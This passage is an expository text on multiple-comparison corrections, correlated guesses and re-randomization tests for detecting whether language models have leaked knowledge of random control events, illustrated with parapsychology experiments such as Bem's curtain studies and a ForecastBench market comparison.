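1. Compare the smallest p-value with α/m.
2. If it passes, compare the next one with α/(m − 1), then the next with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first failure, and report only the models that passed before it.

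A passes, B passes because its p-value of 0.007 is below the limit of 0.00714, and C fails, so the tester reports A and B. The probability that this procedure reports any clean model is at most α. To see why, suppose that k of the m models are clean. When the procedure reaches its first clean model, it has passed at most m − k leaking ones, so the limit at that point is at most α/k. The probability that any of the k clean models has a p-value that small is at most k × α/k = α.

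Holm's limits are never stricter than Bonferroni's, so there is no statistical reason to use the Bonferroni limit to name models. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, call Holm's method uniformly better and suggest that researchers neglected it because it is usually described in terms of rejecting hypotheses, not p-values. They therefore presented it as a way to adjust p-values. The tester multiplies the smallest p-value by 8, the next by 7 and so on, never letting an adjusted value fall below the one before it. B's adjusted p-value is 7 × 0.007 = 0.049.

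Both methods limit the chance of even one false alarm. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed limiting the expected share of false alarms among the alarms raised, which they called the *false discovery rate*. Under their method, the tester compares the p-value at rank i with a limit of iα/m, finds the last rank where the p-value is within its limit, and reports that model and every model ranked above it. In the example, D is the last to pass, with a p-value of 0.024 against a limit of 0.025, so the tester reports A, B, C and D, even though C's p-value exceeds its own limit.

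This method also has adjusted p-values. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, defines the adjusted value at rank i as the smallest m × pⱼ/j over all ranks j from i to m. C and D both get 8 × 0.024/4 = 0.048.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the share of alarms that are false, but only on average over many studies. *Incoherent Values?* overstates this guarantee when it takes a 5% rate to mean that, if k results pass, at most 5% of those k (rounded up) are expected to be false. A procedure can meet the 5% average by making no false alarms in most studies and many in a few. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), in which 77 of 166 tests passed, points out that the method also does not identify which of the passing results are false. If no model leaks, every alarm is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate,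 as Benjamini and Hochberg note.

Under Benjamini–Hochberg, a model's result can depend on which other models are tested, which is a further problem if the alarms are accusations. Suppose the tester adds eight models known to have seen the answers, all with p-values near zero. E moves from rank 5 of 8 to rank 13 of 16 and its limit rises from 0.031 to 0.041, so its p-value of 0.040 now passes even though nothing about E has changed. Holm's method would give the same results for the original eight as before, because once the eight added models had passed, the remaining limits would be those in the table. Holm's method therefore suits a report that names particular companies' models, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search through hundreds of entries for those that deserve a closer look.

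### What a correction costs

Bonferroni has a reputation for destroying statistical power, but in a test with control events, the tester can buy the power back fairly cheaply. The number of events needed is proportional to (zα + zβ)². For 20 models, the limit falls from 5% to 0.25%, which raises zα from 1.645 to 2.807. With 80% power, the number of events grows by a factor of

(2.807 + 0.842)² / (1.645 + 0.842)² ≈ 2.2.

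The factor is about 2.8 for 100 models and about 3.6 for 1,000. Detecting a 10% leak with a hit count takes 620 flips for one model, about 1,330 for each of 20 models, and about 1,710 for each of 100. The factor grows slowly because the tail of the normal curve falls off very fast, so a slightly higher threshold makes passing by luck much less likely.

The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between models on ordinary benchmarks. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons between five open models on four benchmarks. In 11 of them, the benchmark had too few questions to detect a gap as large as the one observed with 80% power. A Bonferroni correction multiplied the required number of questions by 2.11, which raised the count to 14. The size of the gap mattered far more. For the three comparisons with a gap of one percentage point or less,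 the median requirement before the correction was 94 times the number of questions available.

A tester who can't add events to offset a correction for multiple comparisons will lose some findings. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly at the 5% level, and three still did after a Bonferroni or Holm correction. One of those three depended on the choice of analysis, because a second defensible method gave it a p-value of 0.0034, just above the limit of 0.0033.

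### Shared events, shared luck

The 64% figure assumes that the models' results are independent. When all the models predict the same coin flips, their results are independent only if their guesses are unrelated. For example, two models that always guess "heads" will always get the same score.

For coins, the size of the effect follows from how often the models agree. Code heads as +1 and tails as −1, both for a model's guess G and for the outcome Y. The product GY is then +1 for a hit and −1 for a miss. For two clean models, the correlation between their hits is the average of

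G₁Y × G₂Y = G₁G₂,

because Y² is always 1. This product is +1 when the models agree and −1 when they disagree. If they agree on a share a of the coins, the correlation is a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1. The tester can calculate it from the guesses alone, before looking at any outcome.

Models that agree on half the coins have uncorrelated hits, and 20 such clean models have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. At 75% agreement the correlation is 0.5, and that chance falls to about 34%. Mandujano Reyes found a similar drop in a simulation of four equally good models answering the same questions, where the six pairwise tests produced at least one false alarm 19% of the time instead of the 26% expected if the tests were independent.

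The average number of false alarms doesn't drop, however. With 20 tests at 5%, it is one, whatever the correlation. Correlation concentrates the false alarms in fewer studies, so more of them occur together. The probability of four or more false alarms among 20 clean models is 1.6% if the models are independent and about 9% if they agree on 75% of the coins. A tester who sees four models pass the threshold on the same coins may therefore mistake luck on the same flips for independent confirmation.

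Dependence between models matters most when their hits are pooled. The variance of the total is larger than for independent guesses by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between two models' hits. Kotawala uses the same formula, known as the *design effect*, for benchmark questions that come in related groups. For 20 models with ρ = 0.5, the factor is 10.5, so the 20 models are equivalent to 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent ones. Adding more models hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent models can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

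If the tester ignores this and applies the binomial test to all 20 × 200 = 4,000 answers, the test's false-alarm rate is about 31% instead of 5%.

### A million guesses about fifteen sequences

Researchers on telepathy met this problem long before language models. In the autumn of 1937, the Zenith radio company broadcast a weekly experiment across the United States. A roulette wheel in Chicago chose a short sequence, such as five blacks and whites. Ten "senders" concentrated on each choice, and listeners mailed in their impressions. According to Time's *Radio*, some 100,000 people sent in 1,250,000 replies, with 572,873 correct answers where chance would have given 568,215. If all had been independent guesses between two options, the excess would be about 8.7 standard deviations. According to Poundstone's *You Don’t Need ESP to Predict Behavior*, Zenith's foundation put the odds against coincidence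 at 10¹⁹ to one.

The psychologist Louis Goodfellow, who helped to run the experiment, noticed that he could predict the audience's guesses. When he asked students, shoppers and businesspeople to invent a sequence of five heads and tails, 78% began with heads. Listeners sent in sequences like heads–heads–tails–heads–tails almost thirty times as often as an unbroken run of the less popular symbol. When the wheel produced a popular sequence, many listeners were right at once. One evening in October, the majority was right about all five symbols. One evening in November, the wheel gave five circles and then a cross, and the majority was wrong about four of the six.

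There were only fifteen sequences, and Goodfellow showed that ten of them were popular. If popular and unpopular sequences had been equally likely, ten or more of the fifteen would have been popular 15% of the time, a far higher probability than one in 10¹⁹.

If 78% of 100,000 people guess heads on a single coin toss, the hit rate will be either 78% or 22%. If their guesses were independent, as the binomial test assumes, the hit rate would typically differ from 50% by about 0.16 percentage points. But any two of these people agree with probability 0.78² + 0.22² = 0.66, so their hits have a correlation of 0.31, and the hit rate varies as much as it would with about three independent guesses.

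Parapsychologists call this dependence between results the *stacking effect*. It arises when several people guess the same random outcomes. James Kennedy explains it with a smaller case in Psi Encyclopedia's *Dealing with the Stacking Effect*. Three people guess which of two targets an experimenter has drawn. They have heard that two earlier participants both got the same target, so all three choose that one. If they share one draw, they score either three hits or none, each with probability 1/2. If each has a separate draw, the probability of three hits is only 1/8. The expected hit rate is 50% in both cases.

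Greville published a correction for guesses about the same events in 1944, and Pratt rewrote it for non-statisticians ten years later. Thouless and Brier observed in 1970 that the correction usually made results less significant than the binomial test did. For a coin, if h of m guessers say "heads", they score either h or m − h hits in total, so the variance is (2h − m)²/4 instead of the m/4 that the binomial test assumes. If three guessers all agree, the variance is three times as large as the test assumes. If they split two to one, it is only a third as large, so the binomial test can also be too cautious.

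A cruder remedy is to treat the majority's guess on each event as one person's guess and apply the ordinary binomial test. Kennedy notes that this discards information, because a majority of 11 to 9 counts as much as one of 20 to 0.

### Redrawing the outcomes for everybody at once

Kennedy recommends simulation instead of the old formulas. His method is the re-randomization test from earlier, with the added requirement that all guessers face the same redrawn outcomes. For a group of models, the computer records the group's best score in each redraw. A model's adjusted p-value is the share of redraws in which that best score was at least as good as the model's real score, after adding 1 to both the number of such redraws and the total, as before.

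The forecasts stay fixed in every redraw, which preserves any correlation between the models, so the tester doesn't have to estimate it. If all the models are copies of each other, the best score is the score of one model, and no correction is needed. If their guesses are unrelated, the result is close to Bonferroni's. A clean model passes only if its score beats nearly all of the redrawn best scores, which keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%.

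The models' scores have to be comparable. Hit counts on the same coins are comparable, but raw Brier gains vary much more for models that make extreme forecasts, so those models would dominate the list of best scores. Dividing each model's score by its own standard deviation, as in the statistic T, prevents this.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results (2026)* describes the same idea for ordinary benchmarks, where corrections by Westfall and Young and by Romano and Wolf resample the observed scores to exploit the correlation between models that answer the same questions. Control events don't require this resampling because the computer can repeat the actual draw.

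The gain over Bonferroni is modest when the goal is to find a single leaking model. With 20 models that agree on 75% of the coins, the threshold falls from 2.81 to about 2.64 standard deviations, so the test needs about 9% fewer events. The larger benefit is that the tester can get a valid p-value for any summary of the group, including the total number of hits.

The best summary depends on how many models have the leak. If all 20 have a 10% leak, a test of their total score needs about 325 coins, compared with 620 for a test of one model alone. If only one model has the leak, the excess in the total is a twentieth as large, so the same test needs about 130,000 coins. A test of the best score needs only about 1,200 to detect that model. A leak through a shared web-search tool would affect every model that uses it, so a tester who suspects such a leak should plan to test the total.

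### Asking one model many times

Repeated answers from the same model raise the same problem. Suppose a tester asks a model 100 times about each of 200 coins, and it says "heads" 90% of the time. Two answers about the same coin agree with probability 0.82, so their hits have a correlation of 0.64. The 100 answers about each coin therefore provide about as much information as 1.5 independent guesses. A binomial test on all 20,000 answers would treat them as independent, even though they are scored against only 200 flips.

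Repeating the question reduces the randomness in the model's own answers. Suppose leakage makes the model choose the correct side of every coin with a probability of 0.51. If the tester asks once per coin, detecting the leak takes about 15,500 coins. If the tester asks 1,000 times per coin, the share of "heads" answers shifts noticeably towards the correct side. The tester can then use that share as the model's forecast in a re-randomization test and detect the leak with roughly 20 coins, although the total number of answers is similar.

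This works only if the tester separates the lean from the model's general preference for "heads", which would otherwise hide so small a signal. The tester should first subtract the model's average share of "heads", which is allowed because that average depends only on the answers. If the provider discloses token probabilities, the tester can read the probability of "heads" directly instead of repeating questions. Repeated answers add no information if the model always writes "heads", as some did in the coin experiments described earlier.

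### Separate draws and averaged bets

Kennedy's first advice is to avoid the problem by drawing a separate target for each response. A tester who flips private coins can easily do this by flipping new ones for each model. The models' results are then independent even if the models share habits, so the tester can pool their hits in an ordinary binomial test or count each alarm as separate evidence. Giving each model different flips doesn't make comparisons unfair, as different questions would in an ordinary benchmark, because all fair coin flips are equally hard to predict.

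Separate draws are harder to arrange when testing for leakage through public sources, because the number of widely reported random events is limited, and an event from last March may have left a different trace on the web than one from last week. For these tests, it seems better to have all the models answer about all the events and to redraw the outcomes jointly.

Multiplying the e-values from bets requires a fresh draw for each one. Suppose 20 identical models each give heads a probability of 0.6 on the same fair coin flip. If the coin lands heads, each model's wealth grows by a factor of 1.2, and the product is 1.2²⁰ = 38. Since the coin lands heads half the time, a single flip would raise a false alarm half the time.

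In *E-values*, Vovk and Wang (2019) prove that the average of several e-values is always an e-value, however they depend on each other. In the example the average is 1.2 or 0.8, which is a fair bet. They also show that averaging is essentially the best method that treats all the e-values alike and is valid under any dependence. Whenever another such method gives a result above 1, the average is at least as high.

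Averaging raises the wealth a single model needs by about as much as a Bonferroni correction would. If one of 20 models gains wealth and the others lose all of theirs, that model's wealth has to reach 400 before the average reaches 20. In the earlier example of a model with information about 5% of the coins, log wealth grew by 0.0184 per coin, so reaching 400 takes about 326 coins, twice as many as reaching 20. An alarm from the average shows that some model has a leak. To identify a particular model, the tester can require that model's own wealth to reach 400.

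### What a group average can show

If the average hit rate of 20 models is significantly above 50%, it doesn't follow that language models of this kind typically have a leak. *Valid population inference for information-based imaging* (Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes, 2016) shows why.

Allefeld and colleagues examined a common way of analysing brain scans. Researchers train a classifier on each person's scans, then use a t-test, a standard test of an average, to check whether the mean accuracy across people exceeds 50%, the chance level. For most quantities, such as a change in brain activity, a significant average suggests a typical effect, because some people's true values may lie below zero and would pull the average down. A classifier's true accuracy, however, can't be below chance, since it is exactly 50% if a person's scans carry no information and higher if they carry some. The true average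 is therefore above 50% if even one person's scans carry information, so a significant result shows only that some people's do, perhaps very few. In Allefeld and colleagues' simulations, the t-test often gave a significant result when only a small minority of people had an effect.

The argument carries over to models and coins, except for the rare model that systematically picks wrong answers or a file with heads and tails reversed. If two of 20 models have a hit rate of 70%, the other 18 guess, and each model gets 200 separate coins, the pooled hit rate is about 52%. That is 2.5 standard deviations above chance (p = 0.006), even though 90% of the models are guessing.

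To say how common an effect is, Allefeld and colleagues use the lowest score in the group. Let p be the probability that a clean model scores at least that well. If a share γ of all models leak, a randomly chosen model reaches the lowest score with probability at most (1 − γ)p + γ, because a leaking model reaches it with a probability of at most 1. For N independent models, the probability that all of them reach it is therefore at most

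[(1 − γ)p + γ]ᴺ.

If this is below 5% for some γ, the tester can conclude that more than a share γ of models leak. Suppose the lowest of 20 scores is 104 hits out of 200. Then p is 0.31, and the tester can conclude that almost 80% or more of such models leak. A score of 104 would be unremarkable for any one model, but the lowest score among 20 clean models would be about 87. Even with 20 perfect scores, the tester could not conclude that more than 86% of models leak, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05.

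The calculation requires separate draws for each model, because luck on a shared draw could raise all the scores together. It also assumes that the 20 models are a random sample from some population, which is rarely true of a list of well-known models. A tester with enough events per model can instead use Holm's method to identify the leaking models.

### 527 forecasters against the market

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, August 2026) shows how these corrections work at scale. It examines whether any forecaster on ForecastBench had beaten the market. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores models and people on questions about future events. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and for these, forecasters see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. In July the institute reported that AI models had probably reached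 parity with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

The analysis covers 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each. For every entry, Dominus averaged the difference between its Brier score and the market's, and estimated the uncertainty by resampling the entry's questions 2,000 times. Using the Benjamini–Hochberg method at a false discovery rate of 5%, no entry did significantly better than the market and 442 did significantly worse.

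Two entries beat the market significantly before correction, but not after it. An AI system called Cassi beat it by 0.022 (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median forecast beat it by 0.017 (p = 0.017). With 527 tests, the smallest p-value would have had to be below 0.05/527 = 0.000095 to pass on its own. Dominus also made a simpler check, which left out the 437 entries that were significantly worse than the market before any correction. If none of the remaining 90 had a real edge, luck would put about 2.2 of them significantly above the market, and two were.

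The number of entries that did significantly worse rose from 437 before the correction to 442 after it. This is probably because the uncorrected test had a limit of 2.5% in each direction, while the Benjamini–Hochberg limit at rank 442 is 442/527 × 5% = 4.2%. Benjamini–Hochberg can be more lenient than an ordinary test when most of the entries on a list have a real effect.

Dominus argues that the two near misses should be read without correction, because others had named them weeks before the analysis. If they were the only two tests, both would pass Holm's limits of 0.025 and 0.05. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench has used as its human standard since 2024. It is much weaker for Cassi, which the institute named because it had ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. Most of the data behind that ranking must also be in Dominus's test.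 The institute had picked a top performer from a long list, and that selection still biases the p-value of 0.004 downward. Questions that resolved after the July report would give a fairer test.

With 2,000 resamples, the smallest p-value the method can produce is about 0.0005. This is above the Bonferroni limit, so Dominus concludes that Bonferroni can't be assessed. Reaching the limit would take at least 10,539 resamples. But this is a problem only for the entries that did worse. Among the entries that did better, the lowest p-value is 0.004, about 40 times the limit, so none of them passes Bonferroni.

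The comparison is also stricter than the article's headline suggests. The scores it tests subtract the market's error on the day the forecasts were due, although the article describes the entries as losing to the price they were shown. The later price had a Brier score of 0.077, against 0.084 for the price in the prompt. An entry that copied the price in the prompt would therefore do worse than the market by about 0.008 on average, and some of the 442 entries may have done little more than copy it.

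Unlike a random draw, a market price can be beaten by skill alone, so a significant result would not have been evidence of leakage. Nobody can redraw the outcomes of wars and elections with known probabilities, so the analysis had to estimate the spread of the scores by resampling questions. Its author is pseudonymous but published the code and the method for recomputing the figures.

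## What an above-chance result shows

A low p-value means that a result would be unusual if chance alone were at work. The calculation takes for granted that no bias entered through the selection, analysis or reporting of the data, as *Interpretation of gene associations with risk of acute respiratory distress syndrome* explains for genetic studies. Suppose a model calls 120 of 200 coin flips correctly, which has a p-value of about 0.003. Leakage would explain this score, but so would a biased random generator that happens to suit the model's guessing habits, a mistake in the scoring or logging, a selective analysis, or luck. Further checks can tell these explanations apart:

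| Explanation | Observation that singles it out |
|---|---|
| Leakage | The excess disappears when the tester draws the outcomes after the forecasts, and stays when the draw comes first |
| Biased generator and a matching habit | The same guesses also beat 50% against the generator's outcomes from other sessions |
| Scoring or logging error | Random guesses also miss 50% in the same programs, or an independent rescoring gives a different count |
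| Selective analysis | The excess shrinks or disappears in the analysis that the tester had planned, on all the events |
| Luck | The planned analysis confirms the excess, the other checks find no fault, and fresh events bring the rate back to 50% |

Swapping the outcomes between sessions distinguishes a leak from a biased generator, because a leak ties the guesses to particular flips. If a generator favours heads, a model that always guesses heads will beat 50% on other sessions' flips as well as its own. A model that has seen some of its flips will match those but do no better than 50% on another session's.

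Above-chance accuracy that came from luck or selective analysis usually disappears on a fresh set of events. The tester needs a dated record of the original plan to tell which of the two was the cause. The fresh events also have to resemble the old ones. Coins flipped last week can't appear in training text that ended last year, so accuracy that came from remembering outcomes in that text would disappear too.

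If an unpredictable generator drew the outcomes after the forecasts were made, leakage is impossible, and an above-chance result comes from luck or from a fault in the test or its analysis. Experiments on precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events, use this design. If precognition isn't real, they show how often ordinary research methods produce above-chance results when there is nothing to find.

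### Bem's curtains

The best-documented case began when *Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011) reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. All but one gave significant results. In the first, 100 Cornell University students saw two curtains on a screen and clicked on the one they felt had a picture behind it. The computer chose the picture and its side only after the click. Each student made 36 choices. They chose the correct side on 53.1% of the 1,560 trials with erotic pictures (p = 0.01, one-sided) and on 49.8% of the other trials.

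Bem considered whether patterns in the random generator's output might have matched the students' habits. He argued that such patterns would have raised the scores for all pictures, since the erotic ones were scattered at random among the others. In his second experiment, he also compared each of the 150 participants' choices with the targets from the other 149 sessions. The hit rate was 51.7% both before and after he corrected for this baseline, so a general bias in the generator did not explain the result.

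Selective analysis is harder to exclude. Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011), in *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, point out that Bem's first experiment used erotic, neutral, negative, positive and romantic pictures, and that participants beat chance only on the erotic ones. They suggest that Bem might have explained his results differently if participants had beaten chance on the positive pictures instead. A Bonferroni correction for five kinds of picture would raise his p-value from 0.01 to 0.05. Bem presents the effect for erotic pictures as his main hypothesis, but he did not preregister the experiment, so there is no public record of his plan from before he collected the data. Wagenmakers and colleagues also quote a book chapter on writing journal articles in which Bem advised psychologists to examine their data from every angle and "go on a fishing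 expedition" for something interesting.

More studies in the same style did not settle the matter. *Feeling the future* (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016) combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories and obtained a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰. Luck can't plausibly explain that figure, but unreported failures and flexible analyses might. According to two critiques that the paper discusses, eight successes in Bem's nine original experiments were unlikely, given the experiments' power, unless he had left something out. Bem and colleagues answer that he omitted only one exploratory experiment, which he had already presented at a conference, and that their statistical checks found no serious selection bias in the 90 experiments.

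### A replication that both sides designed

The Transparent Psi Project repeated the curtain experiment with a design meant to leave as little room as possible for such disputes. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, describe recruiting a panel of 15 researchers who favoured Bem's interpretation, including Bem, and 14 who opposed it. The panel criticised the plan until both sides rated it highly. Ten laboratories then tested 2,115 people. The software sent the answers directly to a public archive that kept every earlier version, so nobody could delete an inconvenient session without leaving a trace.

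The project planned up to five looks at the results, the first after 37,836 erotic trials and the last after 136,080. It would stop early only if four statistical tests agreed. One used a confidence interval, and the other three used *Bayes factors*. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio whose hypotheses may each cover a range of values. "Chance" is a single hit rate, 50%, but "better than chance" covers every rate above it. A *prior* therefore has to state how much weight each of these rates gets, and the calculation averages over them. The project used three priors for the hit rate:

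- The first gave all rates above 50% equal weight.
- The second, proposed by Bem and two co-authors, put 90% of its weight below 71.2%.
- The third clustered around Bem's own result of 53.1%.

Each Bayes factor had to reach 25 in the same direction.

All four tests supported chance at the first look. The hit rate was 49.89% in 37,836 trials, and Kekecs and colleagues report that this was 72 times as likely under chance as under better-than-chance guessing. That figure corresponds to the prior from Bem's side. The prior with equal weights would give about 210, because it puts much of its weight on rates such as 80%, which the data rule out. Kekecs and colleagues conclude that Bem's original finding was probably an artefact, though they don't claim to have disproved extrasensory perception in general.

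The panel had settled on 51% as the smallest hit rate worth detecting. In simulations, the whole design, including its later looks, had more than a 95% chance of supporting an effect if the true rate was 51%, and more than a 95% chance of supporting chance if it was 50%. According to the project's supplement, *The Transparent Psi Project*, only 49% of simulated studies with a true rate of 51% reached a verdict at the first look. With the 37,836 trials available at that look, an ordinary one-sided binomial test at the 5% level would have detected the effect about 99% of the time. Requiring four strict tests to agree made a clear verdict much harder to reach but protected against false alarms. When the simulated rate was 50%, none of 10,000 studies wrongly supported an effect.

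### Three more studies

In *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025) moved the experiment online and recruited 26,483 people. Their Study 1 used the Transparent Psi Project's sample size and stopped at the first of three planned analyses. The hit rate was 49.48% in 37,836 trials. The preregistered test was one-sided, for rates above 50%, so its p-value was 0.979.

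The researchers noticed that the rate was low and ran a two-sided test that their preregistration had explicitly ruled out, reasoning that the data were public and somebody else would run it anyway. The test gave a p-value of 0.042. They knew that a p-value from a test chosen after seeing the data can't be interpreted in the usual way. This one was also the lowest from six versions of the task, and if there were no real effect, six independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low about 23% of the time. They therefore treated the finding as a hypothesis and preregistered a two-sided test of it on new participants.

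For Study 2, they assumed that the true hit rate was 49.48% and asked how many trials would detect it with at least 95% power. With a two-sided 5% test, the formula for sample size becomes

n ≈ (1.96 + 1.645)² / 4δ² = 3.25/δ².

Detecting a deviation of 0.52 percentage points requires about 120,000 trials. Walleczek and colleagues chose 127,000, based on exact tests and simulations. The hit rate was 49.65%, with a p-value of 0.013, which met the criteria they had set for confirming the hypothesis.

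The researchers planned Study 3 in the same way. The weighted average of the first two results was 49.61%. The formula gives about 214,000 trials for that rate, and the researchers chose 217,800. The hit rate in Study 3 was 50.07%, with a p-value of 0.496. If the true rate had been 49.61%, fewer than one in 100,000 studies of this size would have produced a result this high.

The stated power of Study 2 was optimistic, because a deviation noticed for its size is likely to be an overestimate. If the true rate had been 49.65%, the study would have had only about 70% power. Study 3's estimate had a better basis but still relied partly on the deviation that had started the search. Across all 420,472 erotic trials in the project, including 37,836 from a variant of Study 1, the rate was 49.89%, with a p-value of about 0.16.

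Walleczek and colleagues consider two explanations for the result of Study 2. Participants might have sensed the erotic pictures in advance and avoided them, or the result might be a false positive from sampling error or an undiscovered fault. They find a false positive more plausible because Study 3 failed to repeat the result and no accepted theory predicts it. But they add that a deviation this large would rarely occur by chance, and they leave its source open.

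### A random generator in the guesser's place

To look for faults in the test, Walleczek and colleagues repeated all three studies without people. A second random generator chose the curtains, and the rest of the procedure stayed the same. The hit rates were 49.98% for Study 1, 50.17% for Study 2 and 49.83% for Study 3, none significantly different from 50%. If the program had miscounted hits or recorded the wrong side, these scores would probably have shifted too.

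These runs can't exclude every fault. The control runs for Study 2 came after the participants had finished, so they would not have shown a temporary error that affected only the participants' data. For Study 3, the researchers ran both versions at the same time. A random guesser also can't use leaked information and has no habits that a biased generator could match. If people score well above 50% while the random guesser stays at 50%, scoring errors become unlikely, but leaked information or matching habits could still explain the result.

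Bem reported three control runs of this kind for his original experiment, although Walleczek and colleagues write that it had none. Each run had 3,600 trials, and the hit rates were 49.5%, 50.4% and 49.5%. Bem used the same generator for the guesses and the targets, reasoning that any pattern in one would then appear in the other. This is a weak check for a simple preference for one side. If a generator puts the target on the left 55% of the time, a person who always clicks left will score 55%. If the same generator also produces the guesses, the expected hit rate is only 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5%, an excess too small to notice in 3,600 trials.

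A calculation from the recorded choices is more informative. If the guesser chooses left with probability h and the generator with probability g, and the two choices are otherwise unrelated, the hit rate is

1/2 + 2(h − 1/2)(g − 1/2).

In the Transparent Psi Project, participants chose left 49.08% of the time and the target was on the left 49.88% of the time. Together, these two imbalances raise the expected hit rate by only 0.002 percentage points. If the participants in Study 2 were about as balanced, the generator would have had to put the target on the left about 69% of the time to lower the hit rate to 49.65%. Walleczek and colleagues checked for a side bias and found none. The formula doesn't cover habits such as switching sides too often. Bem's comparison with other people's targets is the better check for those.

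A control run can also give a significant result. Walleczek and von Stillfried (2019), in *False-Positive Effect in the Radin Double-Slit Experiment on Observer Consciousness*, examined a claim that people can slightly dim a pattern of laser light by paying attention to it. The equipment registered an effect even when nobody was present, with a p-value of 0.021, and they concluded that the method was unreliable. Radin, Wahbeh and colleagues (2020) replied that this was one of eight planned comparisons. If all eight were independent and nothing was wrong, at least one would give a p-value below 0.05 about a third of the time. Walleczek and von Stillfried (2020) rejected the reply, saying it misrepresented their method and statistics. A tester who plans several control runs should decide beforehand which result would count as a fault.

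### How often an alarm is right

After an alarm, the tester wants to know the probability that there is a leak. This depends on how common leaks are, as well as on the test's power and false-alarm rate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models leak, and that the test has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. It raises 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones (5% of 900), so an alarm is right 80/125 = 64% of the time. *Creating falseness* uses the same numbers for scientific hypotheses. The general formula is a form of *Bayes' rule*:

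P(leak given alarm) = πP / [πP + (1 − π)α],

where π is the share of models that leak, P is the power and α is the false-alarm rate. The argument of *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* rests on the same three quantities.

Reducing α to 0.5% leaves 4.5 false alarms, so about 95% of alarms are correct. To keep the power at 80%, the tester needs about 1.9 times as many events as at 5%. If only 1% of models leak, 14% of alarms are correct at the 5% level and 62% at the 0.5% level. If the outcomes don't exist yet, no model can leak, so every alarm is false at any level.

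The figure of 64% is an average over all alarms, including those with tiny p-values. An alarm with a p-value just below the threshold is much weaker evidence. Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, calculates that a p-value of exactly 0.05 favours a real effect by only about 3 to 1. If a model's prior probability of leaking was 10%, this raises it to just 25%. A p-value of 0.001 in a well-powered experiment favours a real effect by almost 100 to 1, but with the same prior, there is still an 8% chance that the alarm is false.

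These calculations assume that only luck causes false alarms. If 2% of tests also contained a coding error that always triggers one, the share of correct alarms at an α of 0.5% would drop from 95% to 78%. Lowering α further could never raise that share above 82% unless the power also rose. Particle physicists once measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Walleczek and von Stillfried recall that the effect was far too large for luck to explain and persisted for several years, until the researchers found a small hidden bias in their equipment.

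A second test with fresh events efficiently removes false alarms caused by luck. If the tester retests only the 125 flagged models at the 5% level, about 64 of the 80 leaking models and two of the 45 clean ones will be flagged again. About 97% of the models flagged in both tests will therefore be leaking. Different people writing the code for the second test would also be less likely to repeat a mistake from the first.

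### Two views of the 127,000 trials

Wagenmakers and colleagues use Bem's results to make the Bayesian argument that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. For illustration, they give precognition a prior probability of 10⁻²⁰. Data that were 19 times as likely with precognition as without it would raise this to only 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹. They justify the low prior partly by pointing out that casinos make profits. Someone who could foresee red or black 53.1% of the time, starting with €100 and betting €10 a time, would have a 48.6% chance of reaching €1 million before going broke.

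A Bayes factor is independent of this prior probability, but it depends on how likely each effect size is under the alternative hypothesis. Wagenmakers and colleagues reanalysed Bem's experiments with a standard prior for effect sizes and found almost no evidence worth mentioning for or against precognition. In *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, Bem, Utts and Johnson called that prior unrealistic and, with a different one, found strong evidence for precognition. *Why Bayesian Psychologists Should Change the Way They Use the Bayes Factor* criticises researchers in this debate for using priors that neither express their beliefs nor lead to well-calibrated conclusions.

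The frequentist approach avoids choosing a prior. Researchers preregister one analysis, limit its false-alarm rate, and repeat the study with fresh data if it succeeds. This also addresses selective reporting, which a Bayes factor can't correct by itself. A 2016 meta-analysis of 90 experiments by Bem and colleagues found a Bayes factor of 5.1 billion in favour of an effect, but the curtain experiment, which had looked like one of the strongest, failed to replicate in the Transparent Psi Project. *Failing the Future* (Ritchie, Wiseman and French, 2012) reported three preregistered replications of a different Bem experiment, on memory, and all three failed.

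The Bayesian and frequentist approaches overlap for control events because the chance level is an exact number. If the tester fixes the prior in advance, the Bayes factor against chance is an e-value, so when only chance is at work, it reaches 25 at most 4% of the time.

They can still disagree sharply about the result of Study 2, 49.65% in 127,000 trials. A frequentist who follows the preregistered plan calls it significant, because 0.013 is below 0.05. (At the limit of 0.005 that the Transparent Psi Project used for its supplementary tests, it would not be.) A Bayesian's answer depends on the alternative:

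| Alternative to a hit rate of 50% | Bayes factor for Study 2 |
|---|---|
| All rates from 0% to 100% are equally likely | 13 in favour of chance |
| The prior from Bem's side, extended to rates below 50% | 4 in favour of chance |
| Rates close to the result of Study 1 (49.48%, standard error 0.26) | 9 in favour of an effect |
| Exactly the observed rate, 49.65% | 22 in favour of an effect |

An observed rate of 49.65% is surprising if the true rate is 50%, but far more surprising if it is 40% or 70%. The first alternative gives most of its weight to rates like 40% and 70%, which is why the first row seems to conflict with the p-value of 0.013. The third alternative is the most natural for a replication, because Study 2 set out to test the deviation seen in Study 1. The last row gives the upper limit for any alternative, and nobody could have chosen the alternative that reaches it before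 seeing the data.

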